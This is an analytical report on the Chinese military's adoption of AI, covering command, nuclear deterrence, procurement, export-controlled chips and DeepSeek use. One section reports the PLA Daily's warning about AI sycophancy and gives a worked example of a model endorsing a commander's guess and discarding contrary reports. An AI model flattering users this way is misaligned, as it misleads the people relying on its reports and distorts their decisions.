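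Party control gives the leadership reasons both to want AI in command and to fear it. The PLA has traditionally centralized its decisions. The alternative is mission command, in which subordinates decide for themselves within guidelines from above. In a RAND study, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined how a Chinese switch to mission command could change a war with the United States. RAND's summary lists more aggressive and uncoordinated behaviour in a crisis among the possible results. Xi could avoid that risk if software carried a detailed picture up to headquarters and detailed orders back down. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, also raises the possibility of using AI in command "to overcome potential disloyalty".

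However, the Party controls its army by promoting, indoctrinating, watching and dismissing officers, and it cannot discipline a model in the same way. If commanders come to depend on software, the engineers who train it gain influence over operations without holding a command. It is therefore odd that Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making military AI "politically reliable", although civilian agencies regulate AI-generated content and penalize output that defames the PLA. They suggest the PLA may take the reliability of its own systems for granted.

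The *PLA Daily* rarely defends human command by appealing to Party control. Lim counts well over 20 operational arguments for every one about Party control. He cautions that an operational argument can still serve a political purpose, because an officer who calls commanders irreplaceable is also defending his profession against algorithms and political interference.

### What the officers warn about

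Many of the warnings concern data. In one paper that Bresnick read, experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Other writers pointed out that China has no recent combat data to train its systems on, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of war. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because the enemy is trying to deceive whoever collects it. Researchers propose using simulated data or algorithms that need fewer examples. But a program trained on simulated data learns the simulator's assumptions about the enemy.

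Another common worry is that a neural network can recommend moving a battalion without giving reasons that a commander can check. The commander may then reject good advice because he distrusts the program, or accept bad advice because he trusts it too much. Writers in Bresnick's sample feared both, and Bresnick notes that the American military has similar concerns.

The articles in Wang and colleagues' sample also warn of hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, and errors so unlike human ones that an officer may not think to look for them. They describe "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the system selects and stops considering other explanations. Two PLA analysts, Zeng and Li, expect AI to change the fog of war instead of clearing it, because an enemy can feed the system fake signals, maps and videos. Several researchers want better training for the people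 who use AI. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must know its limits and ask it suitable questions.

### How a flattering model turns a guess into a finding

On 9 June 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu (2026) reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" and blamed training methods and human feedback. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree, sometimes even with obvious mistakes. The newspaper feared that such models would validate choices a commander had already made.

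Suppose a commander suspects that the enemy's armoured reserve is north of a river. Four scouting reports place it there and four place it to the south. If he asked where the reserve was, a sound program would show that the reports were evenly split. Instead he types that the reserve is in the north and asks for the evidence. The model lists the four northern reports, labels the southern ones probable decoys and supports his conclusion. A staff officer copies the northern reports and the conclusion into the daily intelligence summary but leaves out the question. That evening a planning program processes the summary and counts the four reports and the conclusion as five items that point north, with none that point south.

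Suppose the reports are independent and each one doubles the odds in favour of the place it names. Four reports on each side cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the reserve is in the north. Five reports for the north and none against give odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a 97% chance. The probability rises even though nobody has learned anything new about the enemy, because two programs and a staff officer have passed the commander's own guess back to him as intelligence.

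An officer who has not heard the guess could ask the model a neutral question, and the summary could include all eight reports. But both precautions take time, and the software was used to save time.

### False reports from frightened units

The *PLA Daily* discusses data quality often and in technical detail. Lim found about 340 articles that connect AI with training data or its quality, and the annual number rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. One warns that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The newspaper also mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from 6 in all of 2025.

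Lim found no article on what happens when officers who fear a purge enter false reports into military software. For example, a battalion commander who has seen others purged might report that 90% of the unit's vehicles are ready when only 60% are. A decision support system that relies on the report would then plan an attack using vehicles that cannot move. If every battalion inflates its figures, the system cannot find the error by comparing them. The danger is greatest for systems meant to make up for weak commanders. Targeting and submarine-tracking systems are less exposed, as Lim points out, because they learn mostly from sensor data.

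Lim leaves open whether PLA writers have missed this connection or cannot publish it. The second seems more likely. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units send in false reports. An officer who also knows this could easily see that software will learn from those reports, but to publish the point he would have to name Xi's purges as a cause. Some of the PLA's most serious doubts about AI in command are therefore probably missing from the articles that outsiders can read.

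## What Chinese researchers write about AI and nuclear forces

Chinese officers who write about command mostly discuss how AI could help the PLA, but Chinese researchers who write about nuclear weapons worry more about how AI could help the United States. They fear that American forces will use it to find China's nuclear missiles and destroy so many that Beijing could not retaliate. No public evidence shows that the United States can do this today, but the fear gives Beijing a reason to build more weapons and launch them sooner.

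### Two surveys of the Chinese writing

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers. The researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Buckley also spoke to experts and former US officials, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

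La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out that the review reports fears and forecasts, does not demonstrate that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and includes no official statement from Beijing. Press accounts of the review do not report how many of the 100 studies share the fear, so it may be common or merely prominent. Readings of Chinese nuclear writing have been wrong before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* objected to an earlier Times piece on Chinese nuclear "ambition" because the academic study it cited had reached a different conclusion, finding "little evidence" that China was abandoning its strategy of surviving an attack and then retaliating.

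*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the three countries' official statements on AI and nuclear weapons and uses technical, media and industry reports to identify weapons that might use AI. The United States publishes by far the most, followed by China. China joined the United States in a 2024 statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but in its white paper of November 2025 it went back to promising human control of "relevant weapon systems" in general. Outsiders know too little about Chinese nuclear command to tell at which stage a person would have to decide.

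Saalman found that Chinese experts were worried about weaker deterrence, escalation, arms races and nuclear misuse. Like many Chinese military writers, they rely heavily on Western writing about American systems.

Her evidence on Chinese weapons is weaker. It suggests where Chinese nuclear forces could use AI, but is weak evidence that they do. In her summary, she lists the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles (warheads that glide and manoeuvre at very high speed) among the systems into which China has integrated AI-related functions, but in the body of the study she writes only that AI could improve such weapons or that they are likely candidates for it. She acknowledges that open sources do not always show what the AI does.

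### From a hidden launcher to a weaker second strike

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile, hides in a tunnel or under cover, and drives out to fire. It survives mainly because an attacker does not know where it is. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarizes, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University described how AI could help an attacker find these launchers. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had made both China and Russia more worried about their ability to retaliate.

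The attacker first has to detect the launcher. Satellites, aircraft and radars collect more images than analysts can study, and a program trained to recognize launchers could pick out the few that show one. The attacker then has to track the launcher, which means matching a vehicle in one image with a vehicle in a later image from a different sensor. If tracking succeeds, a precise weapon can hit the launcher before it fires or hides again.

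Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, argued in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating* (2025). A *PLA Daily* opinion article in 2021 warned that drone swarms could break through air defences and strike first, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". An American president might find a conventional attack easier to order than a nuclear one. Beijing would also find it harder to respond, because a nuclear reply to a conventional attack would break the promise China has made since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

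The United States would then use missile defence against any Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Chinese security experts find this part the most alarming and have worried about it since the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s. A defence that could not stop the whole Chinese arsenal might still stop a handful of missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that China has to assess whether, in an extreme case, the United States might rely on AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate.

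Chen and Zhu added that AI could undermine deterrence just by making retaliation doubtful, even if retaliation were still possible, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes before anyone fires. If American leaders thought a first strike might work, Chinese leaders would feel more pressure to use their weapons early in a crisis, and American leaders could expect them to do so.

Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology fear that AI-driven cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems before anyone identified the attacker. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024), Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University argue that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. A government cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it does not know who attacked it.

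### Thirty minutes or 90 seconds

Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by using AI and other technologies in its nuclear decision systems. This is the most quoted claim in the Times review.

The number comes from a hypothetical scenario. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, from the French technology site Clubic, both present it that way. Neither article reports a test, a calculation or an American document to support it.

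The claim that AI would speed up US nuclear decisions has better support than the 90-second figure. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials also hope AI will speed up decisions and the delivery of orders. But software can shorten only some of the steps. A president still has to hear the warning, ask questions and choose a response, and 90 seconds is barely enough time to hear the warning.

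Faster decisions would also help less in hunting launchers than the claim suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite detects a launcher leaving its tunnel at 40 kilometres an hour and that the nearest American missile needs 15 minutes to arrive. If Washington takes 30 minutes to decide, the launcher has 45 minutes to move and could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If Washington takes 90 seconds, the launcher has 16.5 minutes and could be anywhere within 11 kilometres. That area is less than a seventh of the size but still far too large for one conventional warhead, so the attacker would have to keep the launcher in view and steer the missile towards it in flight. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, described such a capability when he told the Times that Beijing fears a United States able to strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or moves.

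### How many missiles might survive

In July 2026, the latest Nuclear Notebook, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads, with more in production. Press accounts of the Times review cite a Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 620. Beijing publishes no total, so the difference between these estimates means little. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy roughly 1,800, and Clubic puts their military stockpiles at 3,700 and 4,400 respectively. China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, according to the Times.

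An invented example shows why small improvements in tracking could worry Beijing so much. China has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile and one warhead. The United States attacks them all and destroys each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − *q*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is *q*¹⁰⁰. The last column adds a missile defence that stops each surviving warhead with 50% probability.

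| Chance of destroying each launcher (*q*) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that no warhead gets through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 3 | about 5% | about 22% |
| 99% | 1 | about 37% | about 61% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher is almost certain to face retaliation. At 99%, it has better than one chance in three of destroying every launcher, and a mediocre missile defence raises its chance of escaping retaliation to about 61%. That is why Chinese authors worry about reconnaissance and missile defence together. The attack would still be reckless, because even at 99% and with missile defence, there would be a risk of about 39% that a nuclear warhead reached the United States.

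The real calculation would differ, mainly because the launchers' fates are not independent. Suppose the American tracking program works perfectly in 97% of wars and fails completely in the other 3%, perhaps because China has blinded the satellites it relies on. The average number of survivors is still 3, but the chance that none survive is 97% instead of 5%, and in the remaining cases all 100 do. An attacker who knew only the average could not tell whether its chance of destroying every launcher was 5% or 97%. Neither government can measure the dependence in peacetime, since it comes from failures that would show up only in a war.

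Decoys help the defender by lowering *q*. Suppose China has 100 real launchers and adds 100 dummies that the software cannot tell from real ones. If the United States has enough weapons for 100 targets, about half of the weapons will hit dummies, and *q* cannot exceed about 50%, however good the missiles are.

Submarines would add missiles that could survive because a search on land cannot find them. China has six missile submarines in service, and the United States has 14. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2. A missile with that range could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that the longer-range JL-3 has replaced the JL-2 on deployed submarines.

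Unlike mobile launchers, silos cannot be hidden, so an attacker does not need AI to find them. But the attacker has to break through reinforced concrete and may not know which silos are loaded. Attacking all 320 silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States deploys.

### Bigger arsenals and earlier launches

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American research institute FPRI, warned that better tracking could cause arms races, because a country can offset it by building up its nuclear forces. In the invented example with *q* at 97%, tripling the force to 300 launchers raises the average number of survivors from 3 to 9 and cuts the chance that none survive from about 5% to about 0.01%.

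Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao examine how American military AI affects US-China strategic stability in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025). They argue that Washington has let AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, which makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. They want China to improve its AI-enabled combat capabilities, promote international rules and look for common ground with the United States.

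AI has probably become another argument for a nuclear build-up that Beijing already wanted. It cannot be the original reason, because Xi began the build-up about ten years ago and Chinese concern about missile defence is decades older.

Another answer is launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads explode, so its launchers don't have to survive the attack. This is compatible with a no-first-use promise, at least if the warning is correct. The US Defense Department assessed in 2024 that China was building satellites and ground radars that would give it this option. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted China's growing interest in launch under attack, a closely related posture. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities its nuclear force should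 have.

Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports in its account of the Times review that American speed leaves China to choose between launch on warning and the risk of losing its whole arsenal. Other accounts of the review do not include this point, so it is weak evidence of what the Academy's researchers wrote.

Chinese authors disagree about whether AI would make launch on warning safer. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some expect it to screen sensor data quickly and separate false alarms from real ones, which would give leaders more time. Others object, as the writers on command do, that good data are scarce and that an enemy could deceive the program.

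Suppose a warning program examines 1,000 suspicious events a year and mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. It would raise a false alarm once every ten years on average. That would be a good record for most software, but under launch on warning, somebody would have to catch the mistake within minutes. In a nuclear campaign, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute that Saalman cites. After the purges, Xi might have to judge the alarm with advice from only one general.

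Chinese researchers also want AI for their own missiles. Clubic reports that the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help ballistic and hypersonic weapons get past defences. That would improve the last column of the table for China, but it wouldn't help any more launchers survive. Chen and Zhu suggested protecting the launchers by attacking the enemy's sensors, deceiving its leaders or fooling its recognition software, but warned that such measures could lead to accidental escalation. An American commander who lost satellites in a crisis could easily take the loss for the start of a Chinese attack.

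In 2026 two PLA institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions all the way up the chain of command. Inflated reports and sycophantic software create the same problem, but here the chain of command controls nuclear weapons.

Fear for its arsenal may also make Beijing less willing to limit it. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that The Times suggested this, citing how much smaller China's arsenal is than the American and Russian ones. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Xi has not accepted Trump's calls for China to join arms control commitments. If the United States got better at tracking Chinese weapons, a limit that had looked generous could leave China with too few weapons that would survive an attack. But China had little interest in limits even before AI became a concern, so better reassurance about AI might not change its position.

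Some Chinese authors see ways AI could reduce nuclear risks. Chen and Zhu thought that better reconnaissance could calm governments that distrust each other by giving them more credible information, and that stronger silos could preserve the ability to launch a second strike. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could help verify arms control agreements and make early warning more reliable.

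### What American experts answer

The American experts in the Times review mostly explained China's fear instead of dismissing it. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security thought that the American lead in advanced chips added to Beijing's anxiety. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who has discussed AI and nuclear weapons with Chinese researchers, said that talk of AI killing everyone remains abstract until someone names a mechanism, and that nuclear weapons are among the most likely ones.

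American officers give a firmer assurance about human control. Cotton said that AI must never make nuclear decisions for humans, and Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that these decisions should belong to human leaders alone. This addresses the fear that a machine will start a war by itself, but it does little to reassure a Chinese planner who fears that a human president will use AI to find China's launchers and then order an attack.

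A more relevant reply is that China may have years to adapt. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that what matters is how fast militaries can absorb AI, not how fast the technology improves, and that they absorb it slowly. A model that recognizes trucks in photographs is useful against mobile launchers only after a military has connected it to satellites, commanders and weapons and practised using them together. But silos and submarines also take years to build, so a cautious planner would start well before the threat was real.

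Some Chinese experts doubt that the threat is as great as their colleagues believe. A 2020 article cited by the Jamestown Foundation argued that drones with conventional warheads could not destroy hardened silos and that mountains, caves and distance would protect mobile launchers. It also expressed doubt that anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to track submarines across an ocean.

The American government has tried to find mobile launchers with AI. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program to Find Hidden Nuclear* describes increased spending on a secret effort to anticipate missile launches and track launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The spending is evidence of interest but doesn't show that the effort has succeeded, and China is a far larger country to search than North Korea.

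American planners have the same worry about their own forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists the erosion of a secure second strike among the risks of putting AI into nuclear command. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Saalman cites, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines. It suggested that the United States consider mobile land-based missiles as a backup, although Chinese researchers fear that AI will find missiles of this type.

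The lack of public evidence is only a little reassuring, because the Pentagon would keep a working system secret. Washington would also find it hard to prove that it had no such system, because it would have to show Beijing what American sensors cannot see, which would tell the PLA where to hide its missiles.

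## What purchasing records and displayed weapons show

The PLA has asked Chinese companies and universities for nearly every kind of military AI that its officers write about, and it has signed thousands of small contracts for AI-related work. There is much less public evidence that combat units use the results. A request shows that some PLA office wants a product, and a contract shows that a supplier has promised one. A parade or demonstration shows that an object exists, but not that its software works. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a system has been fielded, meaning that ordinary units have it and train with it.

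### More than 9,000 requests

Probasco and colleagues, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), began with a larger collection of PLA procurement documents from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the ones about AI. They included any document that might involve AI software, hardware that could support AI, or even just the collection, processing or labelling of data, and excluded only medical systems. This left more than 9,000 documents, many of which the researchers read themselves.

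The researchers left out most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, semiconductors and satellites, along with AI for engineering, education and training, which they plan to cover separately. Their results are therefore better evidence about the software that finds targets and advises commanders than about the drones that would attack. They also did not count requests by type, because many notices were vague or covered several tasks, so "many requests" for something could mean 30 or 300. The total number of requests is also not the number of projects, because the collection includes both early announcements of plans to buy and later tenders, and one project may have produced both.

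Some of the requests for decision support concern politics as much as war. The PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media posts and business data, show major events on a map, and predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. If Chinese leaders came to rely on such software, they might understand an American statement in a crisis partly through the software's interpretation of it. Probasco and colleagues think Washington may have to change how it sends signals to Beijing.

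The requested system to control more than 80 airborne assets over more than 200 miles would be hard to build mainly because of the distance, which is roughly that from the Chinese coast to the far side of Taiwan. The radio signals drones normally use travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them at long range. An antenna on the ground can reach an aircraft 200 miles away only if the aircraft is above about 6,000 metres, and cheap drones usually fly much lower. The PLA would need relay aircraft or satellites, which an enemy can jam or shoot down. It has also asked for help with this problem in notices about networks that carry data within swarms and between aircraft and ships.

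The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were about finding, fixing and tracking. One was for recognizing camouflaged soldiers, and others were for helping missiles distinguish a target from its background. A few were for damage assessment. According to the Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, the PLA would probably struggle to assess its strikes on Taiwan fast enough to recommend another attack. The department attributes this to complex coordination, which software that measures damage in drone pictures would only partly fix.

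### Listening for submarines

Probasco and colleagues found especially many requests related to the sea. For surface ships, the PLA wanted to combine data from several kinds of sensors and learn normal traffic patterns so that it could spot ships behaving oddly.

Submarines are harder to find. Navies mostly listen for them, but sound bends as it passes through water of different temperature and salinity. At a thermocline, a layer where temperature changes sharply with depth, the sound of a submarine may bend away from the listener. To pick out a quiet submarine, a program needs data on the normal background noise in that part of the ocean and on how sound is travelling through it that day. The PLA asked for models of ocean noise, salinity, surface temperature and thermoclines. It also asked for software to recognize underwater objects from sonar data and to help torpedoes home in on them.

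A request about water temperature proves little by itself, because oceanographers and fishing fleets need much of the same information. Alongside the requests about torpedoes and sonar, it is probably part of an effort to find American submarines, which are quieter than China's. Some of those submarines would threaten a Chinese fleet on its way to Taiwan, and others carry a large part of America's nuclear second-strike force. The notices do not show which kind the PLA wants to find, and progress against one could help against the other. Americans who already worry that AI will expose their missile submarines could find support in the PLA's procurement notices.

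### Satellites, fake videos and soldiers' phones

The evidence on attacking satellites is more ambiguous. The PLA requested algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, work out their orientation and observe high satellites from lower ones, as well as AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications. But Probasco and colleagues caution that the notices about space were short. An "algorithm" in them might be ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object being observed. The requests for tools to interfere with communications are hard to read as requests for observation.

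One PLA office wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages. Operators would use it to replace faces in videos and generate whole scenes with sound. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) recounts complaints from Chinese military researchers that the PLA lacks people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to produce convincing foreign content. The system would address that weakness. The PLA also sought software to detect deepfakes and requested portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, so the intended audience is not limited to foreign enemies.

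Many surveillance requests were for guarding bases. One listed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. In others, the PLA asked for tools that recover deleted data from phones, check WeChat and Alipay payments for gambling, and scan thousands of people's posts. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets would be soldiers, civilians or someone else. The PLA's own soldiers are likely targets, because those with gambling debts are easy to blackmail or bribe.

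### What a six-month deadline buys

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. That is enough time to adapt an existing model to sonar recordings and show that it runs, but not to design a weapon, test it in all weather and train units to use it. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is building prototypes, has low expectations of any single project and wants to learn quickly what works. The researchers could not find out which projects succeeded.

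A high failure rate would not make this approach wasteful. The contracts in CSET's data, which cover the same two years, average about $256,000 where the notice gives a price. If one in ten produced something useful, each success would have cost only about $2.6 million. Fielding a successful prototype is harder, because the PLA has to connect it to real sensors, protect it from jamming and get thousands of people to trust it.

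Many of the PLA's procurement notices also exclude the newest companies by requiring bidders to have operated for at least three years. An established firm can still bid with a product built on a newer company's model, such as one from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023 and is the Chinese developer that PLA buyers name most often.

### Who wins the contracts

CSET's companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. Most of the organizations won only one contract. The prices listed in 2,090 of the award notices total $535.5 million. The yearly average is about a thousandth of the defence budget announced for 2026, so the PLA must buy most of its expensive technology in other ways, including through classified contracts.

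The PLA's open purchasing of AI is growing, though perhaps not dramatically. Award notices for the first four months of 2023 are missing, so the researchers compared May to December in each year. The number of awards rose about 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249 (the study reports 16%, which does not match its own counts), and their value rose 12.5%.

McFaul and his co-authors then examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent organizations. They called any company that does not describe itself as state-owned a "nontraditional vendor."

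| Type of supplier | Organizations | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State-owned companies received about 63% of the money. One of them, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts, while the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92. Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but these were usually small. Only one such vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010.

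The PLA is buying AI from many companies outside the traditional arms industry, which is what military-civil fusion was meant to achieve. The policy may not have caused this, because China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same period and the PLA might have turned to it anyway. Some vendors may also have undisclosed state ties.

McFaul and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that smaller firms now compete on fairly equal terms. Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. But these rates cover only suppliers that had won at least twice, so they leave out every firm that bid repeatedly and never won. The notices also name only the three most competitive bidders. If the PLA regularly rejected unknown private firms, these figures would hardly show it.

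One private company, Sichuan Tengden, has gone beyond building prototypes. Founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer, it sold its TB-001 armed drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of the PLA buying a complete weapon from a company outside the state sector. The sale shows that a new company can supply equipment the PLA puts into service, but it doesn't show that the drone makes decisions by itself.

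Civilian universities also win PLA contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets for testing drones. An American who shares technical details of AI safety with a Chinese university may therefore be talking to an institution that also supplies the PLA. Tsinghua's contracts don't show that its experts in the unofficial talks with Brookings are insincere, since a large university has many departments.

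### American chips in Chinese military computers

The best specialized chips for modern AI come from American companies, above all Nvidia. The US government banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China in September 2022. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which could help sensors distinguish between types of targets. Military users can also benefit from restricted chips without owning them by renting computing time. In July 2024, a PLA unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer whose operator could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

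Two accounts of a study by the data company WireScreen suggest how the PLA gets around the ban. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, identified a network of 374 companies in more than 3,800 military and government records, including shell companies and firms that sell computing as a service. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages without ending the PLA's access. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* adds that PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times from 2019 to 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800, a related Nvidia chip. The count starts well before the ban, so suppliers may have been free to fill some of the requests.

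In late October 2025 Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found Nvidia chips, including restricted ones, in work by military-linked institutions, but could not determine whether the chips had reached China before the ban. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new and raise no security concern. Old stock is unlikely to account for all the restricted chips in China, because C4ADS (2026), a research group, reported in September that they were still arriving through universities and Southeast Asia. Its findings do not show how many reach the PLA.

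The PLA also seems to be turning to Chinese chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. He told Reuters that the military was increasingly using contractors who claim to use only domestic hardware. Reuters found demand for Huawei chips but could not independently confirm the shift. It counted 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Ascend, filed over about two years by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with close military ties. Researchers file patents after doing the work, so patents probably lag behind purchases, and the low count for Ascend is compatible with a recent change.

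A contractor's claim that its product is purely domestic is also hard to trust. Costello found that procurement records frequently concealed the American chips inside servers labeled "domestic." Both the contractor and the PLA office have reason to call a product Chinese because Beijing is pressing for self-sufficiency.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the PLA cannot rely on American chips and does not need them. McFaul and Bresnick answer that PLA units keep asking for them, although they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses them. The sixteen H100s that one laboratory requested can run a model but are far too few to train one of the world's best. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Even the lower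 figure would cover thousands of requests of that laboratory's size.

Huang may be right that China could meet most direct military demand with its own chips, but the chip shortage could still hold back the PLA indirectly. The PLA's strongest language models come from commercial laboratories, which need very large numbers of chips to train them. This effect is central to McFaul and Bresnick's case for export controls.

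### Military use of DeepSeek

DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and adapt, so a PLA contractor can use one without asking the company. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. A tender that specifies a DeepSeek model is not evidence of this, though the claim may be true. The company did not answer Reuters' questions.

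Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* refers to dozens of procurement documents over six months. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's purchasing site posts every day, so they are better evidence of a preference for DeepSeek over other models than of widespread use.

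In an August 2025 notice, a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for the use of DeepSeek in the command system of a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province sought to connect DeepSeek to a cyber training range with functions named "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". *Artificial Eyes*, by the American security company Recorded Future, says the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. Using a model to translate documents is much less risky than letting it direct vehicles.

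Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is odd because 48 hours would give planners only about 17 seconds per scenario, far less than real planning takes. The system was probably not doing the work that planners do.

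Similar caution applies to papers from the National University of Defense Technology and other institutions that praise DeepSeek's efficiency. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one research team wrote that the model is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can run on platforms such as drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's full models are far too large for a small drone. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy also found R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, too large for this use. They preferred V3 as a more compact alternative, though DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. They may have meant one of the smaller versions that developers derive from these models. The confusion suggests that some PLA authors know the technology mostly secondhand.

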